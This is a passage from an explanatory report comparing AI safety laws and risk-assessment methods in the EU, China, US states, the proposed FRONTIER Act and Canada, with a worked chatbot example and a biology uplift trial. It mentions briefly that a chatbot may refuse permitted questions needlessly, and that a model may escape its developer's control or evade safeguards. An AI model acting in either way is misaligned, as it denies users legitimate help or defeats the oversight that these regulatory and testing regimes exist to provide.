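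Before a high-risk system goes on sale, it must go through a "conformity assessment", which checks it against the Act. Providers do this themselves for nearly all the listed uses. Outside bodies assess some biometric systems and many of the regulated products. The EU therefore requires some third-party checks, but they mostly follow older product-safety rules.

If the benefits department were Irish rather than British, its chatbot might count as high-risk, because the list of high-risk uses includes software that evaluates whether a person is eligible for benefits. A chatbot that explains the rules in general probably wouldn't count, but one that asks a carer what she earns and tells her whether she qualifies probably would. If the chatbot did count, the department, as a public body, would also have to assess its effects on people's fundamental rights before first use and notify the regulator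 of the results.

The duties for listed uses were due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, partly because the technical standards were late. In May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed on the dates in the table.

The dates for the rules on general-purpose models did not change. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the US threshold, poses "systemic risk". Its developer must evaluate it with up-to-date methods, conduct and document adversarial testing, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Of the Western laws, this comes closest to requiring red teaming, though the developer's own staff may carry out the attacks and the Act does not specify how many attempts they must make. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August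 2027 to comply.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025 and endorsed by the Commission that August, details how developers can comply with the Act, including the steps of a risk assessment. The code is voluntary, but developers that follow it can use it to show compliance, while those that don't have to convince the Commission some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Under the code, developers are normally expected to have independent evaluators test the model as well, which goes further than the Act.

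### China's pass marks

In China, a company that offers the public a generative AI service able to sway opinion must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, which the national cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024, lists 31 risks to test for in this assessment, from content that violates "core socialist values" to discrimination, breaches of privacy, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. The company must write at least 2,000 test questions that together cover all 31 risks. It also needs 500 questions that the service should refuse and 500 that it should answer.

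| What the assessor samples | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training data, checked by hand | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Answers to the test questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the service should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the service should answer | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% |

A chatbot could therefore give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and still pass. The limit in the last row, 15 needless refusals in 300, prevents a chatbot from passing the other tests by refusing everything. No EU or US law is this specific, and two assessors following the Chinese document would at least measure the same things. But the company writes the questions and may also do the assessment itself, and the test is a benchmark rather than a red-team exercise. Many of the 31 risks also concern political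 content, so the pass rate is a poor guide to safety in the sense used in Western laws.

A national standard on the same subject, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. It is formally a recommendation, but companies treat it as binding because the regulator looks at the assessment when deciding whether to accept a registration.

### California and New York bind companies to their own promises

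The American state laws, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, cover only "catastrophic risk". Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, describes the definition as consistent across the three. The term means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The benefits chatbot could give carers wrong advice for years without coming under any of these laws.

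Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, disagree with Latham & Watkins about New York's law, giving its threshold as 100 people rather than 50 and saying that a model must also have cost more than $100 million in computing to be covered. Both figures appear in the bill the New York legislature first passed in June 2025. Amendments later brought the law closer to California's, so Latham & Watkins probably describe the current text.

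Under all three laws, a frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year has to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework explains how the company sets its risk thresholds, how it assesses whether a model has crossed them, and how it uses outside evaluators. The laws don't require any particular test, including red teaming, but a company whose framework says it will red-team every model for four weeks has to do so. A company with a vaguer framework has fewer specific commitments to meet. Companies can also rewrite their frameworks, provided they publish the new version with a justification.

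Developers must also publish a report on each new frontier model, and large developers must include summaries of their risk assessments. California and New York differ mainly in how quickly a developer must report a critical safety incident. The deadline is 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, or 24 hours in either state if lives are in imminent danger.

### What the Illinois auditor has to report

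Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, is the first US law to require audits of frontier developers. New York City has required bias audits of hiring software since 2023. SB 315 passed the Illinois House by 110 votes to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic, which will both have to pay for audits under the law, supported the bill, the Daily Herald reported.

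The duty begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. From then on the developer must hire a third party every year to check its compliance. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, SB 315's official title, the auditor's report has to contain:

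- whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the requirements
- any material deviations, the reasons for them, and recommendations for improvement
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether named senior staff have the power to implement the rules
- the people who carried out the audit
- how the auditor manages conflicts of interest, and any that its staff have
- the method, and the kind of information reviewed
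- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results

The audit covers compliance with "the requirements of this Section", meaning section 10, though both law firms describe it as an audit of compliance with the Act. Section 10 covers the framework, the reports on new models, the quarterly summaries of risk from the company's internal use of its models, and the ban on misleading statements. Reporting incidents to the state comes under section 15, so the auditor doesn't have to check whether a developer has reported a serious incident. The auditor might still notice a failure to report, because the company has to explain in its framework how it identifies and responds to incidents.

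The audit also won't establish whether the company's risk thresholds are sensible. Section 10 lists ten topics that a framework must address, and an auditor can object if one is missing. But a company can make weak commitments on all ten, keep them, and still pass the audit.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a copy it has redacted itself. It may remove whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency also receive the redacted copy. If they ask for access to the report, the Act gives it to them "with redactions". However, another clause exempts any unredacted copies they hold from freedom-of-information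 requests, so the drafters seem to have expected officials to obtain some.

The first audit reports may take a while to appear, because the Act specifies when a developer must hire an auditor but not when the audit must be finished. The duties to have a framework and to have it audited both start on 1 January 2028, so on that date there would be no Illinois record to examine. By then, however, a large developer will have operated under a Californian framework for two years, and an auditor could use that record.

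### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act) with four colleagues on 23 July 2026. The bill sorts frontier developers into three tiers by size, and developers in the larger tiers must also meet the duties of the smaller ones.

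| Size | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Outside check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | None |
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Yearly compliance audit |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Yearly compliance audit and continuing assessment by an IVO |

The federal compliance audit repeats much of the Illinois wording. An auditor would check whether a large developer has followed its own framework, would report the same seven things, and might have to work on the company's premises without taking notes. The federal version is stricter in two ways. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for frameworks, so a company could not write one that commits it to very little. A company that redacts a published report would also have to send the department the full text.

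Very large developers would have to permanently retain an independent verification organisation (IVO), an outside body that the Commerce Department licenses. The IVO would judge whether a company's safeguards are adequate, even if the company has kept every promise. At least every six months, it would send a report to the company and the department at the same time, so that the company could not edit it first. The company would have 14 days to say what it will do about any recommendations, and the IVO would have another seven to say whether it thinks that is enough. If the IVO concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

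Under the test of adequacy in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. Taken literally, a model expected to bring $10 billion in benefits would pass even if it had a 1% chance of causing $900 billion in damage, because the expected damage would be $9 billion. Nobody can estimate the benefits or the risk well, and the company will know more than the IVO about the benefits. The department could tighten the test through its rules for IVOs, but the definition is in the bill.

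The Secretary of Commerce could issue emergency orders to frontier developers of any size. An order could suspend the training, release or internal use of a model for up to 45 days, based on a preliminary judgement that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer would have 10 days to request a hearing, at which the department would have to justify the order. Except on constitutional claims, the developer could not go to court until the Secretary issued a final order. A final order would require written findings and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making new findings. Deliberately violating an order could lead to up to ten years in prison.

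The bill does not require anyone to red-team a model. The term appears only in the section on state law, in a passage that would bar states from requiring developers to disclose red-team results that concern catastrophic risk.

That section bars states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, third-party auditing, and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the clause's targets, so the word "new" does not seem to exempt laws that already exist. States would keep their general laws, their rules for organisations that deploy AI, their protections for minors and their own procurement rules.

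LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still showed the FRONTIER Act before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, was pushing for the committee to take it up that month and add rules on containing models. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found in mid-September that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor. The FRONTIER Act had not become law by early December. If Congress doesn't pass it before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

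### Government access before release

The federal government has acted without a statute of this kind. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that calls for a voluntary framework giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not create a licensing requirement.

On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 article in the legal publication Lawfare, argues that these interventions amount to licensing in practice.

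Formally, no developer needs a licence, meaning a permission without which it may not act. But any company that watched a competitor lose two products for 19 days has good reason to treat the government's invitation as a condition of release. The argument against calling this licensing is that a licensing system usually has published criteria, a deadline for the decision and a right of appeal. The Information, a technology news site, reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. If so, developers bear the main burden of a licence without its usual protections, which is arguably worse than licensing. Outsiders can't tell what tests the government runs or what would make a model fail them.

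The FRONTIER Act would address part of this by making its emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any other attempt to restrict a model on that ground. Officials might still be able to use export controls if they gave a different reason, such as keeping technology from a foreign rival.

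### A developer with $600 million in revenue

Suppose a company had $600 million in revenue last year, trained a model with 2×10^26 operations, and has spent $3 billion on developing AI over the past 36 months. The training run used twice the threshold of 10^26 operations, so the company is a frontier developer under every US text. Its revenue is above $500 million, so it is also a large frontier developer under the three state laws.

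The FRONTIER Act uses revenue over 36 months. If the company earned $600 million in each of the three years, its total is $1.8 billion. That exceeds the $50 million threshold, and its $3 billion in spending exceeds the $1 billion threshold, so the company is "large." To be "very large," it would need more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, and it has neither. It would therefore need a compliance audit but no IVO.

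| Text | What the company has to do | Outside check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53, in force | Publish a framework and risk summaries; report incidents within 15 days | None |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same, with incidents reported within 72 hours and registration every two years | None |
| SB 315, from January 2027 | Register yearly and report incidents within 72 hours; publish a framework from January 2028 | Yearly audit from January 2028 |
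| FRONTIER Act, if enacted | Publish a framework, register yearly and report incidents within 72 hours; obey any emergency order | Yearly compliance audit, no IVO |
| June 2026 order | Nothing compulsory; the government may ask for early access | None |

The result depends on what period the $600 million in revenue covers. If it were the total for three years, at $200 million a year, the company would not have the main duties in any of the three states, including the Illinois audit. The federal result would stay the same.

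Because the rule applies only to companies that meet both tests, it could also exempt some of the biggest spenders. A laboratory that spent $20 billion over 36 months but earned only $4 billion would not need an IVO, although it might well be training more dangerous models than a company that needed one. Emergency orders would still apply to it.

The two laws differ more in their penalties than in their duties. If the company ignored the audit requirement for 100 days, Illinois could fine it up to $1 million for a first violation, about 0.17% of a year's revenue. The FRONTIER Act counts each day as a separate violation, so the maximum would be $100 million, or about 17%. A developer could therefore find it cheaper to pay the fine in Illinois but cheaper to get the audit under the FRONTIER Act. The company's training run was also 20 times the EU's threshold, so if it sells in Europe, it already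 has a duty to do adversarial testing.

### One national rule or several state rules

Supporters of a single national rule say companies shouldn't have to follow a different law in every state. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors promise clear rules in place of what one of them, Scott Peters, calls a "fifty-state patchwork" (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, 2026). Scott Franklin adds that basing coverage on AI spending will spare start-ups. Levi and colleagues note that the Trump administration also strongly opposes state laws that regulate AI developers.

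So far the state laws are fairly consistent. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the three laws as nearly identical in their definitions, requirements and enforcement. OpenAI has endorsed them as the basis of a de facto national standard, which it calls "reverse federalism". Latham & Watkins expects that a company already complying in California and New York will need only modest adjustments for Illinois, apart from the audit. Franklin's point about start-ups is also weaker than it sounds, because the states already exempt companies below $500 million in annual revenue from their main duties, whereas the FRONTIER Act could cover a heavily funded company that earns $20 million a year.

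The sponsors have a better case about the future. On 7 December 2026, the first day of California's new legislative session, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced the AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act, or Assure Act. The bill is numbered AB 1, according to her office's announcement, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026). It would put outside auditors inside major AI companies and extend California's rules to more of them, according to Washenko's *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (2026). State officials could also halt the training of a model in an emergency, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *California lawmakers introduce Assure Act to place auditors inside AI firms* (2026), which cites a Wall Street Journal report. California had already passed two laws in September on IVOs and a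 register of AI auditors, which StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) describes. If the Assure Act passes, a developer could face emergency stops from both California and, under the FRONTIER Act, the federal government.

Opponents of a national rule worry that it would remove protections and put too little in their place. Most of their public objections concern an earlier text, the draft Great American AI Act that Obernolte and Trahan released in June, which would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that labour unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats attacked the draft within days. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a safety group's complaint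 that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

The July bill addresses some of these objections. It leaves consumer protection law in place where that law governs how organisations use AI, and its IVOs, daily fines and emergency orders make it tougher on the largest developers than any state law in force. But its bar on state laws has no end date, which is worse for the states.

The bill delays the federal framework and audit requirements for a year after enactment but does not delay the bar on state laws. If courts adopt the interpretation in the sponsors' summary, California could no longer enforce the framework requirement in SB 53, and for up to a year no federal requirement would replace it. The bar also protects AI developers of every size, while the federal duties apply only to those that train a model with more than 10^26 operations. A state could not order an audit of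 catastrophic risk at a company that trained a dangerous biological model with a tenth of that computing power, even though no federal rule would cover the company. Congress could fix both problems with short amendments.

Illinois has already adopted a compromise. SB 315 lets the state's emergency management agency designate federal rules that are at least as strict as Illinois's own, including on independent audits. A developer that follows the designated rules counts as complying with Illinois law, and Illinois can still penalise a developer that breaks them. Companies would have one set of duties, and states could still act if the federal government weakened its rules or stopped enforcing them. But the arrangement depends on each state agreeing that the federal rules are strict enough, and supporters of a national rule don't want to rely on that agreement.

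The next Congress will probably have to settle the matter. Democrats will control both chambers from January, and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork to survive the change, though a federal standard could still follow. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) notes that the June draft, which nobody has formally introduced, could conflict with some of California's new proposals. A company planning its compliance today has to prepare for the Illinois audit in 2028, even though a federal law might replace it before then.

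## Carrying out a risk assessment

Most laws that require a risk assessment let the developer choose the method. The published methods differ more in terminology than in substance, and nine steps cover most of what they require.

NIST's framework divides this work into four functions: govern (set policy and assign responsibility), map (understand the system and its setting), measure, and manage. The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) divides it into commitments that developers of the largest models can sign, and these match NIST's functions only roughly.

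| Step | NIST function | EU Code of Practice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Define the system and its use | Map | Describe the model, its versions and its expected uses |
| 2. List hazards and the people affected | Map | Identify risks, including some that every signatory must cover |
| 3. Trace how each hazard leads to harm | Map | Write scenarios and model the risk |
| 4. Estimate likelihood and severity | Measure | Test the model and estimate the risk |
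| 5. Compare with a threshold | Manage | Decide whether the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin |
| 6. Choose safeguards | Manage | Add safety and security measures |
| 7. Reassess the residual risk | Measure, manage | Repeat the cycle from step 2 |
| 8. Record who accepts it | Govern | Assign responsibility and justify the decision to proceed |
| 9. Set triggers for a new assessment | Govern, manage | Monitor the model and update the report on it |

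Signatories complete the whole assessment cycle before they release a model in the EU, and may release it only if they find the risk acceptable. CSET judged that the *Safety & Security Chapter* goes far beyond the industry's current practice. The Future of Life Institute's online copy of the chapter includes a statement from its drafters that they expected the duties to fall on only 5 to 15 companies. These duties don't apply to a benefits department, but it can follow the same steps in the same order.

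### The benefits chatbot, step by step

The department and figures in this example are invented. The assessors first write down what they are assessing: the model and its version, the store of web pages, the guardrails and the department's instructions to the model. They expect 50,000 conversations a month with about four answers each, or 200,000 answers. They also note unplanned uses. Charity advisers will probably put their clients' questions to the chatbot and pass on the replies, so its mistakes will harm some people who have never seen it.

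The next step is to list the hazards. Besides wrongly discouraging a carer or leaking stored conversations, the chatbot could tell someone that he qualifies when he doesn't, leaving him with an overpayment to return. Signatories of the EU code must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the model. They then look for others in sources such as incident databases, expert panels and interviews with the public. Complaints about the department's telephone advice line are another good source, because human advisers have made similar mistakes for years.

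For each hazard, the assessors write out the steps that could lead to harm, as reactor engineers do for accidents. In the carer's case, the steps might begin with a page going out of date and end with her finding out too late to recover the money. The department can then see where it could interrupt the sequence.

Suppose 0.5% of answers are wrong about eligibility, users act on 10% of those, and each user who does so loses £400. The expected loss is then 200,000 answers × 0.5% × 10% × £400, or £40,000 a month. The 10% is the more optimistic of the earlier guesses about how often users skip the linked page and act on a mistake, and the less optimistic guess is 45%.

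| Answers wrong about eligibility | Loss if 10% act on them | Loss if 45% act on them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | £40,000 a month | £180,000 a month |
| 0.1% | £8,000 a month | £36,000 a month |

Cutting the error rate to 0.1% reduces the loss by four-fifths whichever guess is right, so the department can decide to improve the answers without knowing how users behave, but it must know this before it can call the remaining loss tolerable. The error rate is uncertain too. If experts reviewed 1,338 answers and found seven of these mistakes, the estimated rate would be about 0.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2% to 1.1%.

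The assessors compare the estimate with a threshold that the department set before anyone saw the results. If the department had agreed to tolerate a loss of £10,000 a month, £40,000 would fail and £8,000 would pass, at least on the optimistic guess. The UK government mentions a stricter criterion, common in other industries, of accepting a risk only once it is "as low as reasonably practicable". Under that rule, if another £2,000 a month of checking would cut the loss from £8,000 to £3,000, the department should pay for it even though £8,000 already passes.

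Safeguards can act anywhere along the path. The department could correct its pages or let claimants who received wrong advice backdate their claims. If backdating reduced the average loss from £400 to £100, the total would fall to £10,000 a month without any change to the chatbot.

The assessors then have to measure again, because safeguards have side effects. Suppose the department gets the error rate down to 0.1% with a stricter guardrail that also refuses to answer 5% of questions, or 10,000 a month. If 1% of the users refused an answer give up on a £400 claim, they lose £40,000. With the remaining £8,000 loss from errors, the total is £48,000, which is worse than before. An assessor who had just multiplied the old loss by the guardrail's success rate would have reported a large improvement.

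Someone then accepts the residual risk in writing, with a date and reasons. The UK advice recommends naming the individuals accountable for key decisions. The EU code sets out one way for large companies to separate the roles, in which the executive who oversees risk assessments must not also run research or product development. In the department, the person who accepts the risk should not be the project manager whose launch date depends on that decision.

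Finally, the assessors list the events that would make the assessment out of date. For the chatbot, these might be a new model version, the yearly change in benefit rates, traffic above 300,000 answers a month, or a weekly sample with more than 0.2% of answers wrong about eligibility. The EU code's examples include a serious incident or near miss, new tools for the model, and evidence that the original tests were poor. Developers generally also have to update the reports on their most capable models every six months.

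### Rare and very large harms

The same calculation is much less useful for a leak of all the stored conversations. Suppose the assessors put the chance at 1 in 1,000 a year and the cost at £50 million. The expected loss is £50,000 a year, or about £4,200 a month, so the leak ranks below the wrong answers even after the department's improvements. If the chance is really 1 in 100, the expected loss is about £42,000 a month and the leak ranks above them. The department can't find out which is right by waiting, because it would need about 3,000 years without a leak to be 95% confident that the yearly chance was below 1 in 1,000.

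Even with a correct probability, an expected-loss calculation treats losing £4,200 every month as equal to a rare loss of £50 million, although a department can sustain the first indefinitely and the second might end the service. The difference is greater for a pandemic, because the people it kills gain nothing from the years without one. The FRONTIER Act's test of adequacy, which weighs a model's expected benefits against its catastrophic risk, would have the same weakness.

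Many organisations instead use a grid, scoring likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and multiplying the two. Wrong advice about eligibility might score 5 for likelihood and 2 for severity, making 10, while the leak might score 1 and 5, making 5. The scores are only ranks, but multiplying them treats a severity of 5 as two and a half times a severity of 2. In this example the harms are £50 million and £400, so the larger is 125,000 times the smaller.

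The ends of the scale cause the most trouble. If the top severity box is "over £10 million", the leak gets the same severity score as a catastrophe that kills a million people. If the bottom likelihood box is "under 1% a year", a 1 in 200 chance gets the same score as a 1 in a million chance. Teams can also lower their scores by splitting a risk. Wrong advice about eligibility scores 10 as one entry, but if the team lists it separately for four benefits, each entry might score only 6.

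Risk matrices are quick to use and get people to discuss risks they would otherwise ignore. The EU code allows risk estimates to be given as matrices, verbal ratings or probability ranges. Matrices sort everyday risks reasonably well, provided that any risk in the top severity column is assessed separately, whatever its score.

### Canada's scored questionnaire

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires federal departments to complete a form, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, before they use an automated system to make or support decisions about people. Departments fill it in when design begins and again before launch, then publish the result.

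The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes a form with 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. The two largest categories are the data the system uses (55 points) and the system's effects on people, communities and the environment (52). Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover consultation and safeguards. If a department earns at least 80% of those 77 points, it deducts 15% from its risk score. The final score, as a percentage of 169, determines the impact level.

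| Level | Score | Outside experts who review the system | Who may make the final decision | Staff training | Who approves the system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I, little or no impact | 0–25% | None | The system | None | No special approval |
| II, moderate | 26–50% | At least one | The system | Written documentation | No special approval |
| III, high | 51–75% | At least one | A human | Documentation and courses | The department's deputy head |
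| IV, very high | 76–100% | At least two | A human | Documentation and recurring courses, with proof of completion | The Treasury Board |

The table's requirements come from the directive's 2023 text, except the number of experts, which comes from the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. Some details may have changed since. The government's *Progress on AI in government* reports that amendments in June 2025 strengthened testing and the accountability of senior officials. *SCITUS* (2026), a proposal for adapting NIST's framework to Canada, describes an independent audit as compulsory at level IV, but neither the 2023 text nor the guide requires one. Peer reviewers give expert advice before launch, and the department may choose and pay them.

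A hypothetical system that scores 90 points for risk, or 53%, is at level III. If it earns 62 of the 77 points on the safeguards questions, a deduction lowers its risk score to 76.5, or 45%, which puts it at level II. With 61 points, it gets no deduction and stays at level III, which, unlike level II, requires a human to make the final decision.

The form is public and the same for every department, so outsiders can compare systems. But its points don't measure probability or money, and adding them up can hide a severe harm. A system with the maximum score for effects and zero in every other section would reach only 31%, or level II. In practice, such a system would also score points in other sections, though perhaps not enough to reach level IV.

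Departments that don't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for questions about safeguards, because the department gets no credit for a measure it can't confirm. But on questions about risk, a department that knows little about its system can get a lower impact level than one that has investigated. Peer reviewers provide some protection, because their first task is to check the answers against the evidence. If they find discrepancies, they should not continue until the department has dealt with them. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of Canada's public register of government AI, notes that impact assessments depend on institutional incentives and on how officials carry them out.

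The benefits chatbot might not need the form. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* excludes a chatbot that directs clients to government websites, but includes software that recommends approving or denying a benefit. A chatbot that tells a carer whether she qualifies falls between the two. If she believes a wrong answer and never applies, no official makes a decision about her, so a rule about decisions can easily fail to cover the worst harm on the department's list.

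### Thresholds for what a model can do

The Canadian form suits systems with a known purpose. A frontier developer can't foresee everyone who will use its model, and nobody has useful statistics on how often people use AI to help build weapons. Safety frameworks therefore mostly base their thresholds on a model's capabilities, which developers can test.

Under the EU code's standard approach, a developer defines measurable tiers of capability for each risk, including at least one that the model hasn't reached, and describes the safeguards that each tier would require. It also estimates when it will have a model that passes the highest tier reached so far. Developers still have to estimate the probability and severity of harm, but they may do so in words. When they decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must leave a safety margin in case the model improves after the tests, the tests didn't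 bring out its full ability, or users get around the safeguards.

The UK government recommends making thresholds so specific that different observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed them. For example, "the model could help someone make a biological weapon" is too vague, because almost any textbook could help a little. An invented threshold that is specific enough is "novices with the model complete a set of laboratory tasks at least twice as often as novices with only the internet". The government also suggests setting a lower buffer threshold that triggers action early. In this example, the developer might add safeguards when novices with the model complete the tasks 1.5 times as often, so that the safeguards are working before a model reaches the main threshold.

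A threshold like this doesn't measure how likely an attack is. The effect of doubling a novice's chance of success depends on how many people try, and choosing a factor of 2 rather than 3 is still a judgement. The UK government also concedes that predefined tests are unlikely to detect every risk, and suggests that assessors consider unexpected findings and expert forecasts too. Even so, a developer can use a testable threshold to determine when it has to act, which it couldn't do with an estimate of "low probability, high impact".

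### A trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a test much like the one in that threshold. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without instruction on five tasks that modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

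The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%), and the trial found no significant benefit. The AI group did better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding against 55.3%, but this difference wasn't significant either. It was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Hong and colleagues then pooled all the tasks in an analysis they hadn't planned beforehand, and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62.

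The central estimate of 1.42 is just under the invented buffer of 1.5, but the top of the range is well above the invented main threshold of 2. A developer would do nothing if it went by the central estimate, but would add its strongest safeguards if it went by the upper end. A testable threshold therefore has to specify which figure counts, and the EU code's safety margin is a reason to choose the upper one.

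So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial like this would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. Participants had just four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the models to analyse. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. On the other hand, the researchers provided the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and they used models without the filters that block dangerous requests.

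The trial's largest limitation is its age. Participants used models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and got GPT-5 only in the final weeks. Developers have since released several stronger generations, and the public has had more practice using them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate even for when the trial was run. For assessing a model released in late 2026, the trial is good evidence that a model with high scores on biology benchmarks doesn't automatically make novices competent in a laboratory, but poor evidence that the new model gives them little help.

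The trial also provides a rare test of expert estimates of such risks. In a companion study, subject specialists and forecasters with strong track records predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Their predictions were about twice the actual rate for the internet group and five times the actual rate for the AI group. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial around even higher success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%.

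These experts were predicting the outcome of an eight-week experiment with a known design. Estimates of the yearly chance of an AI-assisted pandemic involve many more unknowns, and nobody can check them against a result in the same way. Still, because the experts gave figures, others could see how large their error was and in which direction, whereas a forecast of "moderate benefit" would have fitted almost any result. A developer that uses such numbers should therefore publish the range and the reasoning, and should not let a release depend on whether the estimate is 0.1% or 0.3%.

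### Signs of a poor assessment

A reader can often recognise a poor assessment from its dates and signatures. Suppose the department sets its limit at £10,000 a month in March, measures a loss of £14,000 in May, and publishes a limit of £15,000 in June. It may have a good reason. The UK government expects thresholds to change as knowledge improves, and developers revise their frameworks. By November 2025 Google DeepMind's had reached version 3.0 and Anthropic's version 2.2, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025). But if the department raises the limit just after a failed test and doesn't explain why the old one was wrong, it has probably fitted the limit to the result. Signatories of the EU code must date each version of their framework and explain what changed, so a reader can compare those dates with the test dates.

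Another bad sign is an assessment that doesn't name the person who accepted the risk. If "the project board" accepted it, no one person has to defend the decision when carers start losing money. An assessment should also state what would change the assessors' minds. Developers that follow the EU code must describe the foreseeable conditions under which their justification would no longer hold. Without such conditions, an assessment tends to stay in force even when the model or its use changes, because nobody is obliged to reopen it.

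Selective evidence is harder for outsiders to spot, so the EU code requires developers to give the regulator at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and more on request. For the chatbot, a reader could ask for the answers that the experts marked as wrong and check whether any of the errors classed as "minor" involved telling a carer not to claim.

A document can have all the expected sections and still be a poor risk assessment. METR (2025), a research organisation that tests AI models, published a sample safety framework that any company may copy. The sample is based mainly on the EU code and has risk tiers and the other expected headings, with blanks for a company to fill in. METR warns that it does not believe the sample reduces risks to acceptable levels.

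## Carrying out a red-team exercise

The benefits department's assessors can estimate how much a wrong answer would harm a carer, but not how easily somebody could get the chatbot to give one. A red team finds this out by trying to get wrong answers from it. Red teaming has no settled method, and *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), a survey of real exercises and research, asks whether the practice is concrete enough to build regulation on. The most detailed official procedure is the Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025), which has 15 steps, from management's decision to launch a red team to a follow-up on the fixes.

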